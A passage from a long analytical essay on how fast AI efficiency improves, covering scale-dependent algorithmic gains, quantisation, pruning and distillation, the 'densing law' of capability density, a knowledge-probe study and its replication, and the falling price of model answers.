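3. Divide by the computation used: 2.5 × 10^25 / 10^25 = 2.5.

The first calculation includes the effect of one year's growth in computation, a factor of three, so it gives 3.3 instead of 2.5. A study that compares today's models with a 2012 design includes more than a decade of growth. Companies probably compare algorithms every few months, so Davidson expects the bias in their own figures to be small.

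Davidson's numbers are invented, but the MIT fits give a rough idea of how large the bias could be. If a gain grows as C^γ, tripling computation makes the first result 3^γ times the second. His example implies γ is about 0.26. For the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, γ was 0.33, which would make the bias 1.43-fold. For all the tested refinements between the 2017-style and the modern Transformer, γ was only about 0.045, for a bias of 1.05-fold. The bias should therefore be small in a typical year, unless larger models behave very differently from these small ones.

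Measuring more often doesn't solve the problem of discovery, however. The Chinchilla correction gave almost no benefit at 10^20 FLOP, so researchers limited to runs of that size would have had little reason to look for it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on computation could delay the discovery of such methods as well as reduce their benefits. Forethought also concludes that past progress is a poor guide to what researchers would find at a scale nobody has reached, and that they might find more there, or less.

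Developers have the data to settle much of this. OpenAI, for example, has long tracked its models' perplexity on text held out of training, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports results for its models since GPT-3.5. With scaling curves for each year's methods on the same text, OpenAI could do both of Davidson's calculations. Davidson asks companies to publish such figures.

A study of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, provides some indirect evidence. According to *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee, METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) quotes a passage in which METR was confident that faster growth of training computation hadn't caused the acceleration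 in late 2025. But training computation may still have been growing, so the finding doesn't show what would happen if it stayed constant. Critics pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computation was growing even faster than its models' capabilities, and that the company had removed much of the data from the public report.

### What remains of the product

For a fixed level of performance, the efficiency gain can be multiplied by the fall in the price of compute, even if that gain depends on scale. If a dense model needs 4 × 10^25 FLOP to reach some level, a mixture of experts needs 10^25, and the price of a FLOP has halved, reaching that level costs an eighth of what it did. For a lower level that the mixture of experts reaches with 10^20 FLOP, the efficiency gain is only 1.1-fold, so the cost falls 2.2-fold. So no single figure for algorithmic efficiency applies to every level of performance.

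When the gain from an algorithm depends on scale, it is hard to say how much algorithms and compute each contributed at the frontier. Suppose developers switch from dense models to a mixture of experts and also scale up their training runs from 10^20 to 10^25 FLOP. Measured in dense-model FLOP, effective compute rises from 10^20 to 4 × 10^25, a 400,000-fold increase. The larger runs alone would have increased it 100,000-fold, and the new method alone, at the old scale, 1.1-fold. The product of these two gains is 110,000-fold, so a further factor of about 3.6 arises only because the developers did both. A rule such as the Shapley value can divide that factor between algorithms and compute, but it can't show what either would have achieved alone. The 400,000-fold total is still correct as history, but the claim that the two together beat "either alone" has no definite meaning unless it specifies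 the scale at which each acts alone.

The reference method matters as much as the scale. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers and assume they have a constant 2-fold efficiency advantage over dense ones. The efficiency of these same models grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow at all when measured against a dense Transformer.

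The dependence of algorithmic gains on compute growth matters most for forecasts. Cheaper chips provide only a small part of the growth in computation that forecasts rely on. According to the MIT fits, the 2017-style Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows 1.7-fold a year when training computation grows fivefold a year. If budgets stayed constant and computing power per dollar rose by 40% a year, about the rate of Moore's Law, the advantage would grow by only 12% a year.

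## How much do quantisation, pruning and distillation save?

Besides using better training methods, developers can make a model cheaper by shrinking an existing one. They can store its parameters with fewer bits (quantisation), remove some of the parameters (pruning) or use the model to train a smaller one (distillation). Engineers usually mean these techniques when they talk about compressing a model. The savings can be large, but some come from a few steps that can each be taken only once, and some are already counted in chips' speed ratings.

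### Fewer bits per parameter

A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible bit patterns and a 4-bit number has 16. Quantisation replaces each parameter with the nearest value that the shorter format can represent. Parameters are often much larger or smaller than those values, so the computer first divides a group of them by a common scale, s. For a list of numbers x, Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, write the procedure as

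q(x) = round(x / s) and x̂ = s · q(x)

where q(x) is what the computer stores and x̂ is the approximation it recovers.

The 4-bit format in Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Suppose the largest parameter in a group is 0.12. Dividing it by a scale of 0.02 gives 6, the largest value available. A parameter of 0.046 becomes 2.3, which rounds to 2, so the computer recovers 0.04. A parameter of 0.004 becomes 0.2, which rounds to 0. One unusually large parameter reduces the precision of its whole group, so newer formats use small groups. In NVFP4, 16 parameters share an 8-bit scale, which brings the true size to about 4.5 bits per parameter.

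The memory a model needs is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight to give bytes. For 70 billion parameters:

| Bits per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB |
| 8 | 70 GB |
| 4 | 35 GB (39 GB with NVFP4's scales) |
| 2 | 17.5 GB |
| 1 | 8.75 GB |

A smaller model also runs faster. When a chip serves only a few users at once, it spends most of its time fetching parameters from memory, so a model a quarter of the size can produce text up to four times as fast.

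Quantisation can halve the number of bits only four times, from 16 to 1, for a total factor of 16. Moore's Law, as a doubling every two years, takes eight years to deliver the same factor, but it could continue after that. If quantisation alone had to match the 3.3-month doubling that Xiao and colleagues estimate for capability density, it would reach the 1-bit limit in just over 13 months. Chips already support 4-bit arithmetic, so developers who use it have only two halvings left.

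### Where quality starts to fall

In practice the series may end before it reaches 1 bit. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits and found that shorter numbers act like a loss of parameters. If P is the number of bits, a model with N parameters performs like one with

N_eff ≈ N(1 − e^(−P/γ))³

where γ is a fitted constant. The cube is there because the parameters, the intermediate results and the model's memory of earlier text all lose precision. At 16 bits the factor in brackets is close to 1, and it falls faster and faster as P shrinks.

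Halving the bits per parameter lets twice as many parameters fit in the same memory, so it helps only if each parameter stays more than half as useful. Kumar and colleagues estimated that the best precision for training is 7 to 8 bits. They also estimated that below 4 bits, a model would need more than four times as many parameters to make up for the lost precision. Four times the parameters at a quarter of the bits take up as much memory as the original, so there would be no saving.

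"Scaling Laws for Precision" found that quantising a model after training does more damage the more text per parameter the model was trained on. The paper suggests that longer training packs more information into the parameters, so rounding them destroys more. Past some point, further training makes the quantised model worse. Developers now train small models on far more text than they once did, about 2,000 tokens per parameter for Meta's Llama-3-8B, compared with about 20 under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. This lets them use fewer parameters but makes those parameters harder to store in fewer bits. The savings from smaller models and from quantisation therefore aren't independent, and multiplying figures measured on different models will probably overstate the total.

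The exact numbers from 2024 have not held up well. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that a precision law of this kind deviated significantly from results at low precision, although it confirms that training on more text can eventually do harm. *QuEST* (2025) describes a training method that is stable even with 1-bit parameters. Its best trade-off between size and quality was at about 4 bits, slightly ahead of 3 bits and clearly ahead of every higher precision. So better methods can lower the best precision, but they haven't removed the diminishing returns. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) still models a parameter's worth as a curve that flattens as bits are added.

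### Training in 4 bits

Quantising a finished model reduces only the resources needed to run it. To reduce the resources needed for training, developers have to train the model using numbers with fewer bits, and small rounding biases can build up over a long training run.

Castro and colleagues measured the loss of quality by fitting a scaling law to models trained with their 4-bit method. A 4-bit model performed like an 8-bit one with 64% of the parameters and 94% of the training text. Going from 8 bits to 4 doubles the number of parameters that fit in a given amount of memory, but if each is 64% as effective, the effective number rises 1.28-fold. These factors come from models with 30 million parameters, so they may not hold for large ones.

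Training also sped up less than the change in format suggests. On an Nvidia RTX 5090, the forward pass, which is all that a finished model needs, ran up to four times as fast as at 16 bits. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, ran up to 2.3 times as fast. Because the backward pass makes up about two-thirds of the work, training as a whole sped up by a factor of 2.6 at most. These figures come from timing individual blocks of a model rather than complete training runs.

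Nvidia's researchers tried 4-bit training at a much larger scale, training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, it scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, against 62.62% for a model trained in 8 bits. On coding it averaged 56.7% against 59.5%, a gap the team suspects is partly noise. Its final loss was about 1.5% higher. The researchers ran these tests at 16 bits, so the scores show that 4-bit training works but don't measure how well the model performs when it also runs in 4 bits.

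Much of the training was done at more than 4 bits. The team kept 16% of the main layers at 16 bits because training broke down when all the main layers used 4. The master copy of the parameters stayed at 32 bits. Training memory therefore shrinks by much less than the format's name suggests.

In 2026, 4-bit training still required keeping some layers at higher precision. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best parts of several methods, including work by some of the *Quartet* team. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts on a trillion tokens each, with the last 15% of layers kept at 16 bits. The final loss was less than 1.2% higher than with 16-bit training for the smaller model and less than 0.81% higher for the larger one. When they put every layer of the smaller model in 4 bits, training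 broke down after 300 billion tokens.

A close variant of their method had worked without any 16-bit layers on small models and short runs. The ranking of the methods they compared didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first. Both findings are reasons to distrust precise figures from small experiments, including the 64% and the 7 to 8 bits.

We can use these results to estimate roughly what a fourfold chip rating is worth in training. If 15% of the work stays at 16 bits and the rest runs four times as fast, the total speed-up is

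1 / (0.15 + 0.85/4) ≈ 2.8

A run would need about 27% more computation to make up for a loss that is 1.2% too high, according to the 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues. That reduces the gain to about 2.2-fold. The true gain could well be lower, because the 2020 exponent may not suit these models and some computation outside the main layers stays at higher precision.

### Removing parameters

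Pruning sets some parameters to zero, usually the smallest ones, so that the computer can skip them. It harms accuracy least when developers are free to remove the least important parameters, wherever they are in the model. Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks*, cite a nearly 13-fold reduction in parameters with no loss of accuracy. But chips multiply whole blocks of numbers at a time, and they can't skip a block that contains only scattered zeros. The gain in speed is negligible, and a model can even run slower with 95% of its parameters removed.

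Nvidia's compromise is the 2:4 pattern, in which at least two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. Because the zeros are so regular, the chip can store just two values from each group, note their positions and do half the multiplications. Mishra and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, recommend this procedure:

1. Train the full model.
2. In each group of four parameters, set the two smallest to zero.
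3. Repeat the whole training session from there, keeping those parameters at zero.

Nvidia's A100 chip is rated at 312 trillion operations per second for ordinary 16-bit matrices and 624 trillion for matrices in the 2:4 pattern. In practice, multiplication gets close to twice as fast only when the matrices are large. The survey *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) also reports a nearly twofold speed-up.

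The pattern helps much less with training, because the zeros have to lie along the direction in which the chip adds up its products. *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains that the backward pass uses the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so the zeros no longer line up. A developer who follows the procedure above therefore trains the model twice and gains one factor of two when it runs.

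Pruning also saves less memory on a model that is already quantised, because the position of each remaining parameter takes 2 bits however short the parameter is. At 16 bits, a group of four parameters shrinks from 64 bits to 36, a saving of 44%. At 8 bits, it shrinks from 32 to 20, or 38%. If 4-bit parameters used the same kind of index, the group would shrink from 16 bits to 12, or 25%. The 70-billion-parameter model would then need 26 GB instead of the original 140 GB, a 5.3-fold saving rather than the eightfold saving you would get by multiplying fourfold for quantisation by twofold for pruning.

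### Training a small model on a large one's outputs

In ordinary training, a language model learns from the one token that actually comes next in the text. In distillation, a small model, the student, learns from the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, gives to every possible next token. After "the cat sat on the", the text may continue with "mat", but the teacher might give "mat" 50%, "sofa" 20% and "moon" almost nothing. The student adjusts its parameters to minimise

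−Σ p_T(a) · log p_S(a)

where p_T(a) and p_S(a) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token a. Researchers disagree about why this helps. One explanation is that the probabilities of the wrong answers carry information too, for instance that a sofa is more like a mat than the moon is.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) tested when distillation saves computation. The students and teachers had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens. Distillation beat ordinary training only if the student's training budget stayed below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and if the teacher already existed or had other uses. When a teacher was trained for a single student and its training was counted, ordinary training always produced a better student with the same total computation.

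In distillation, the teacher can require far more compute than the student. Training a student with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. A teacher with 10 billion parameters has to process the same tokens to supply its probabilities, which takes 2 × 10^21 FLOP, more than three times the student's own training. If the developer first has to train that teacher on 200 billion tokens, that takes another 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, bringing the total to about 24 times the compute needed to train the student alone. A company that has already built the teacher as a product can leave out the teacher's training, which is most of the total.

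A better teacher model doesn't always help. Busbridge and colleagues found that a student's performance first rose with the teacher's quality and eventually fell, because a weak student can't imitate a much stronger model. With enough text and computation, distillation never beat ordinary training for a model of the same size. Distillation can bring a small model closer to the best performance possible at its size, and do so with less computation, but in these experiments it didn't raise that limit.

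### Compressed models and their originals

If compression removes most of a model's parameters but keeps most of its ability, the smaller model should have a higher capability density (more effective parameters per actual parameter) than the original. Xiao and colleagues checked this for five models that Meta, Nvidia and Google made by pruning or distilling larger ones.

| Original | Compressed models | Denser than the original? |
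|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-minitron-4B | None |
| Gemma-2-27B | Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-2B | Only Gemma-2-9B |

The result surprised them, since pruning is supposed to remove the least useful parts of a network. They suggest that developers didn't train the smaller models enough during compression. This is plausible, because a pruned network has to relearn what it lost, but they didn't test it by training the models for longer. Experiments by Busbridge and colleagues point to another possible cause, which is that some student models were too weak to learn well from their teachers.

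A compressed model can be useful even if its density is lower than the original's. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model performs like a reference model with 16 billion, so its density is 2. If a compressed version with 4 billion parameters performs like a reference model with 6 billion, its density is only 1.5. It is weaker than the original, but it needs about half the computation for each token. The strong form of the claim is that models keep their abilities as they shrink, but four of these five lost more ability than a reference model would have if retrained from scratch at the same fraction of its size.

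Five models from two families are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that pruning and distillation of this kind contributed little to the rise in density among new models. Quantisation can't explain any of the rise, because density is calculated from the number of parameters, regardless of how many bits each one uses.

### Counting the same bits twice

Nvidia rates its GB200 as four times as fast at 4-bit computation as at 16-bit, and a model stored in 4 bits takes up a quarter of the memory it needs at 16. Together, these changes make the model run only about four times as fast, because the two gains don't multiply into a 16-fold speedup.

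Suppose a chip needs 20 milliseconds to fetch a 16-bit model's parameters from memory and 8 milliseconds to do the arithmetic (both figures are invented). In 4 bits, the chip has a quarter as much data to fetch, which takes 5 milliseconds, and does the arithmetic four times as fast, which takes 2 milliseconds. If it fetches and calculates at the same time, the slower task determines the total, which falls from 20 milliseconds to 5. If it does one after the other, the total falls from 28 milliseconds to 7. The gain is fourfold either way, because the same change makes both tasks four times as fast.

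A 16-fold gain would require a model with a quarter of the parameters, each using a quarter of the bits. This is possible, but the smaller model would have to match the original while running in 4 bits, and a score measured at 16 bits doesn't show that it can. Nvidia's later GB300 is rated for six times as much arithmetic per second in 4 bits as in 16. A model limited by arithmetic could gain up to sixfold on it and one limited by memory about fourfold, but no model would gain the 24-fold that comes from multiplying the two.

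Pruning can be counted twice in the same way, because the A100's higher rating applies only to models that already follow the 2:4 pattern. Counting quantisation and pruning as gains in the model means removing the effects of number formats and sparsity from the thousandfold speed-up that Merritt reports for Nvidia's chips, which leaves a factor of about 31. Epoch AI's price-performance estimate mostly excludes shorter formats, so it can be multiplied by a separate saving from quantisation, but only once, not every year.

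## Does the model size needed for a given ability halve every few months?

Small models built from scratch have improved much faster than compressed copies of larger ones. Xiao and colleagues quantify this improvement with their densing law, under which the highest capability density among open models doubles every 3.3 months. If the law holds, a developer can match the best model of a given size a little over three months later with half as many parameters.

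### From a test score to a number of parameters

Models small enough to train cheaply do little better than guessing on hard tests, so a few cheap training runs can't directly show how many parameters a reference model would need to get a given score. Xiao and colleagues therefore work in two steps, first predicting loss from model size and then score from loss.

For the first step, they trained six models with between 5 million and 828 million parameters, each on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They measured the loss on the answers to test questions, including the reasoning behind each answer, which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote for them. They then fitted

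L = a·N^(−α) + b·D^(−β)

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and a, b, α and β are constants. The formula has the same shape as the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, but without a floor.

The second step relates the loss to the test score S:

S = c / (1 + e^(−γ(L − l))) + d

Here c, γ, l and d are fitted constants. The curve is S-shaped. The score stays near chance at high loss, climbs steeply as the loss falls, and flattens near the top. The team fitted the curve to larger, well-trained models, including some from MiniCPM-3, its own family of small models. It left two models with tens of billions of parameters out of the fit, and the curve predicted their scores well.

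Running both steps backwards turns a score into a size:

L̂ = l − (1/γ) · ln(c/(S − d) − 1)

N̂ = ((L̂ − b·D₀^(−β)) / a)^(−1/α)

N̂ is the effective parameter size. D₀ is the number of tokens that the imaginary reference model trains on, which Xiao and colleagues set at 1 trillion. The density is N̂ divided by the actual number of parameters in the model being measured.

They calculated it for 29 models released since Meta's Llama-1 in February 2023, using five tests: MMLU, a set of hard logic problems called BBH, the mathematics test MATH, and the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP. Llama-1 had a density below 0.1, while Google's Gemma-2-9B and the team's own MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. Through the models that set a new record, the team fitted the line

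ln ρ_max = A·t + B

where ρ_max is the highest density so far and t is the number of days since Llama-1's release. A came out at about 0.007, which gives the 3.3-month doubling.

In one of their examples, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, does about as well as Mistral-7B, released 127 days earlier, with roughly 35% of the parameters. This works out to a halving every 84 days. Using MMLU alone, they also find that growth sped up by half after the release of ChatGPT, from a doubling every 144 days to every 95.

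Xiao and colleagues posted these results as a preprint in December 2024, and a later version appeared on the cover of *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the later version covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. This lowers the estimate of yearly growth from nearly 13-fold to nearly 11-fold. The trend held up when the team added models, but the same team used much the same method both times, so any flaw in the method would affect both results.

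### Extra training text counts as extra parameters

The reference model trains on 1 trillion tokens, but the models under study can train on any amount. Suppose a developer copies the reference recipe exactly and changes only the amount of text, D. The effective size N̂ then follows from

a·N̂^(−α) + b·D₀^(−β) = a·N^(−α) + b·D^(−β)

If D is larger than D₀, N̂ must be larger than N, so the model's density is above 1 even though nobody has improved the method or the quality of the text.

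Invented numbers show how large this effect can be. Suppose both exponents are 0.3 and, at 1 trillion tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model's error from limited text is half its error from limited size. The model's density then rises 2.5-fold, from about 1.2 with the 1.4 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama-1 to about 3.0 with the 15 trillion it used for Llama-3. If the two errors are instead equal at 1 trillion tokens, the density rises 11-fold between the same two amounts of text. So the extra text alone could account for anything from a modest part to most of the 30-fold rise between Llama-1 and the densest models of 2024.

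Training on more text takes more computation. By the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, training an 8-billion-parameter model takes 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP with 1.4 trillion tokens and 7.2 × 10^23 with 15 trillion, about 11 times as much. Running the model requires the same computation per token in both cases.

The extra training can save a lot of computation overall if people use the model enough. In the invented example with a density of 3.0, the 8-billion-parameter model performs like a 24-billion-parameter reference model that takes only a fifth as much computation to train. But the smaller model uses about 31 billion fewer FLOP for each token it processes, so it makes up for its extra training after about 18 trillion tokens. A popular chatbot may well process that many, but a research model almost certainly won't.

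Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density mainly to more text and better text. Only better text raises density without longer training runs, and the amount of text can't keep growing at this rate for long. Another 11-fold increase would take a small model to about 160 trillion tokens, and Tsinghua University warns that publicly available data already barely keep pace with demand.

Density also doesn't account for how many tokens a model produces before it answers. A reasoning model can match a larger one by writing ten times as much, which uses up some or all of the computation that its smaller size saves. Xiao and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest that a future version of the law should compare models by the FLOP needed to run them instead of by their parameters.

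### How reliable is the yardstick?

The reference curve extends far beyond the models used to fit it. The largest had fewer than a billion parameters and was trained on at most about 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of D₀. An error that multiplied every density by the same factor wouldn't affect the trend, but an error in α would, because the effective size depends on the loss raised to the power −1/α. If the fitted α were 10% too low, effective sizes would seem to grow about 11% too fast.

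MiniCPM-3-4B gives some reason to worry about this. It is three times as dense as the reference models, and better text can't explain the difference because those models trained on the same collection of text. MiniCPM-3-4B may have trained on much more than a trillion tokens or with a better procedure, or the curve may be wrong at this size. We can't tell which from the density figure alone.

There is also a tension in how the team describes density. According to Tsinghua University, the core hypothesis is that fully trained models of different sizes have the same density if their developers used the same process. But the preprint describes progress as a rise in the exponent α, with loss falling as N^(−α). If better methods raise α to α′ and leave the constant in front unchanged, the density is

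ρ = N^(α′/α − 1)

which grows with the size of the model. Raising the exponent from 0.30 to 0.31, for instance, gives a density of 2.1 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 2.4 for one with 400 billion. The difference is small here, but it is the same problem as with scale-dependent gains in training. A single density figure for a generation of methods may not exist.

### Record-holders and leaked questions

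Fitting the line only through record-holders makes sense if the question is what the best developers can do. But every density estimate has some error, and a model that sets a record is likely to be one whose density was overestimated. Releasing more models creates more chances for a large overestimate, so the record can rise even if typical models don't improve. The line's good fit (R² of about 0.93) is weak evidence for the trend, because a series of records can only go up.

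The models with the highest density are also not the most capable. Llama-3.1-405B was among the best open models when Xiao and colleagues wrote, but it didn't have the highest density. They explain that developers rarely have enough computation and text to train such a large model fully. The law thus describes how fast the best small models improve. It doesn't show that developers could halve the size of the most capable models every few months, and few people outside the leading companies know how large those models are.

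Test questions that leak into training data are another problem. Xiao and colleagues tried to limit it by studying only base models, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions, because instruction data may resemble the tests. They note that many developers now include such data in the first stage of training anyway, and they leave the resulting error for later work to address. They also say that some developers tune their models too closely to benchmarks. Where possible, Xiao and colleagues used the scores developers had published for their own models.

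Constant leakage would raise all the densities without changing the trend. Leakage would speed up the trend only if it got worse over time, which is plausible when training sets grow more than tenfold and include a lot of text written by other models. Even small distortions can matter, particularly near the top of the S-shaped curve, where a slightly higher score means a much larger effective size.

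Five of the preprint's ten authors work at ModelBest, and the team releases its MiniCPM models for phones and other devices with little memory. The team urges developers to aim for density instead of raw performance, advice that suits a maker of small models. It has a stake in the result, and it also chose the tests, trained the reference models on its own text and set some of the records. The result could still be right, and Google's Gemma-2-9B reached about the same density as MiniCPM-3-4B. But a test by an outside group with different reference models would be a much better check than the same team's second set of 51.

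### Memory and the chip of fixed price

When the team combines density with Moore's Law, it uses the growth of computing power per dollar, although memory is often what limits a chip that runs large models. Replacing the 2.1-year doubling of computing power with ALLPCB's 4.1-year doubling of memory bandwidth lengthens the combined doubling time from 88 days to about 93. (The bandwidth figure is per chip, not per dollar, so this is only a rough substitute.)

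The mistake changes the headline result very little, because hardware contributes so little to it. The more important question is whether density itself keeps doubling.

### How many facts fit into a parameter

There is a physical reason to doubt that the model size needed for recalling facts halves every few months. A model has to store the year a provincial university opened, because it can't work that out as it would a sum. If every year from 1500 to 2025 is equally likely, storing the answer takes about 9 bits, and no model design can reduce that.

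In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li cites two measurements of how much a language model can store. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and Morris and colleagues found about 3.6 bits. At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model can hold between 1.75 and 3.5 gigabytes of facts, however well its developers train it.

A limit of this kind must eventually stop the densing law for any test that requires knowledge. If the published rate of one doubling every 3.5 months had continued from February 2023 to October 2026, a developer could match a 7-billion-parameter model from the start of that period with about 1.2 million parameters, fewer than the smallest reference model had. At 4 bits each, those parameters would hold about 0.6 megabytes of facts. That might conceivably be enough for some narrow skill, but surely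 not for MMLU, which covers subjects ranging from law to medicine.

Li, the chief scientist of the AI assistant company Pine AI, tested whether facts per parameter had increased. He assembled 1,400 questions about facts of increasing obscurity, such as the founding years of universities and the specialities of little-known computer scientists. He then used six models of increasing size to sort the questions by difficulty. A question went into a model's level if that model answered it correctly and the next smaller one didn't, and questions that none of the six could answer went into the hardest level. After he removed ambiguous questions, 1,311 remained.

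Among 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose by about 16 percentage points with every tenfold increase in size (R² = 0.91). Li then tested for a change over time with 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, by fitting

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · log₁₀(N) + β₂ · months

The coefficient β₂ is the monthly gain for models of the same size. If knowledge per parameter doubled every 3.5 months, waiting 3.5 months would help as much as doubling the model's size, so β₂ would be β₁ · log₁₀(2) / 3.5. Li puts this predicted value at +0.0129 a month, or about 15 percentage points a year. The measured value was +0.0013, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033.

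This rules out the densing law's rate for rare facts by a wide margin, but it is consistent with slower improvement. The best estimate is a doubling in just under three years, and the top of the interval corresponds to a doubling about every 14 months. A doubling every two years, as in Moore's Law, would give a coefficient of about +0.0019, well inside the interval.

Scores on other tests did rise for models of the same size. Li collected the figures that developers had published:

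| Test | Models | Change at fixed size, points per month |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 30 | +1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | +0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | +0.58 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | +0.03 |
| Li's rare facts | 100 | +0.13 |

Li concludes that some of a model's parameters store facts, while others hold skills such as reasoning or the rules of language. Better training can fit skills into fewer parameters, and the densing law describes this reduction, but facts still need as many parameters as before.

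Another explanation for the table is that GPQA and MMLU questions have leaked into training data and Li's new questions haven't. SimpleQA is evidence against this, because its questions are also public and its scores barely moved, though ten models is a small sample. Some of the rise on GPQA probably comes from models reasoning at length before they answer, which uses more computation per answer, rather than from denser parameters. Such reasoning helps little with rare facts, adding 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs of models with and without it.

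Refusals could hide some progress in Li's test, which scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. On the hard fifth-level questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85%, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Neither model is in the time test, which covers open models, but if newer open models also refuse more often, their scores understate how many questions they could answer correctly. In an earlier version of the study, Li deducted a point for every wrong answer, so a refusal scored higher than a wrong answer. The monthly change was then −0.0010, so the lack of improvement doesn't depend on how he treats refusals.

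### The replication

That earlier version attracted attention mainly because it claimed to reveal undisclosed model sizes, including 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), two researchers who sign as Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis with Li's code and found serious faults in it.

The paper said that a model's score at each level could fall below zero, but the code raised negative scores to zero. This inflated the scores of small models, which often guess wrong, and changed the slope used to estimate the sizes of large ones. Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. A quarter of the questions about researchers could refer to more than one person. The only accepted answer to a question about which country Cape Simpson is in was Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica each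 have a Cape Simpson.

Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. They don't believe the new figure either, and take the change as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices. If ten times the parameters add only 16 points to a score, an error of 5 points doubles the estimated size. The densing law also converts scores to sizes, though with a different curve, so it is open to the same kind of error.

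Li replied that he and his AI tools had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, without outside review, and that he had known the paper was premature. He agreed that it was not honest to give a single estimate for a model whose size is secret. His revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes many ambiguous questions and gives ranges, such as 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5.

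The result about time held in every check Benjamin and Lawrence ran. They tried allowing for differences between companies and between model families, excluding reasoning variants, excluding the open models Li had used to set the difficulty levels, and scoring with and without the floor at zero. The monthly change was always within 0.004 of zero, far from the +0.0117 that the densing law implied in that version. Comparing models from different dates only requires the differences between their scores to be right, so the comparison can be sound even if the estimated sizes are wrong.

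They disagree with Li that the result falsifies the densing law. They say he has shown that it fails on his questions, but that Xiao and colleagues never meant it to cover recall of facts, and that scores on MMLU and HumanEval have risen a great deal for models of the same size. Their reading is fairer if the law is only a claim about the tests it was based on. But Xiao and colleagues write about capability in general, and people who quote the law seldom add that it leaves out knowledge of rare facts.

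Benjamin and Lawrence nevertheless call the densing law "very suspect" on other grounds. They object to the tiny in-house reference models and ask whether the trend might come just from developers spending ever more computation on small models. The training-text arithmetic above suggests that a good part of it does. They also accuse the team of using statistical tricks to inflate the result, but they don't say which tricks, so that charge is weak.

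Li's finding may reflect developers' lack of interest in obscure facts rather than a limit on how much models can store. One reader of the replication doubted that the rarest knowledge is worth training on when a developer could use synthetic examples and problems with checkable answers instead. In that case, facts per parameter would stay flat by choice, and might rise if developers saw a reason to train on more obscure facts.

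Memory also matters again when a model has to recall facts. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicts Li's scores better than the number active for each token (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). Benjamin and Lawrence think the gap is partly an artefact, but they confirm that a mixture of experts with 600 billion total parameters recalls facts like a dense model of that size. Such a model saves computation on every token, but the chip still has to hold all its parameters.

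The number of facts a model can store per parameter has barely changed, so the amount of knowledge that fits on a chip of fixed price grows about as fast as memory gets cheaper. Compression therefore adds little to the gains from cheaper hardware for someone who wants a model on a phone or a cheap chip to store as many facts as a large one. A small model can look facts up in a search engine instead, but this takes extra time and computation for each answer, and works only if the model detects that it lacks a fact.

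## How fast does the cost of a given ability fall when both gains are counted?

The price of an AI model's answers reflects both better chips and better software, so it is the closest thing to a direct measure of their combined effect. Recent estimates based on the cost of whole answers suggest that this price falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 13 a year, compared with 1.4 for Moore's Law. But competition also lowers prices, and the price of a token can fall much faster than the cost of an answer.

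### Epoch AI's 13-fold a year

The 13-fold figure comes from *The Plunging Price of Thought*, a September 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, they estimate that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls by about 47% a quarter. At that rate, the cost halves every 3.2 months.

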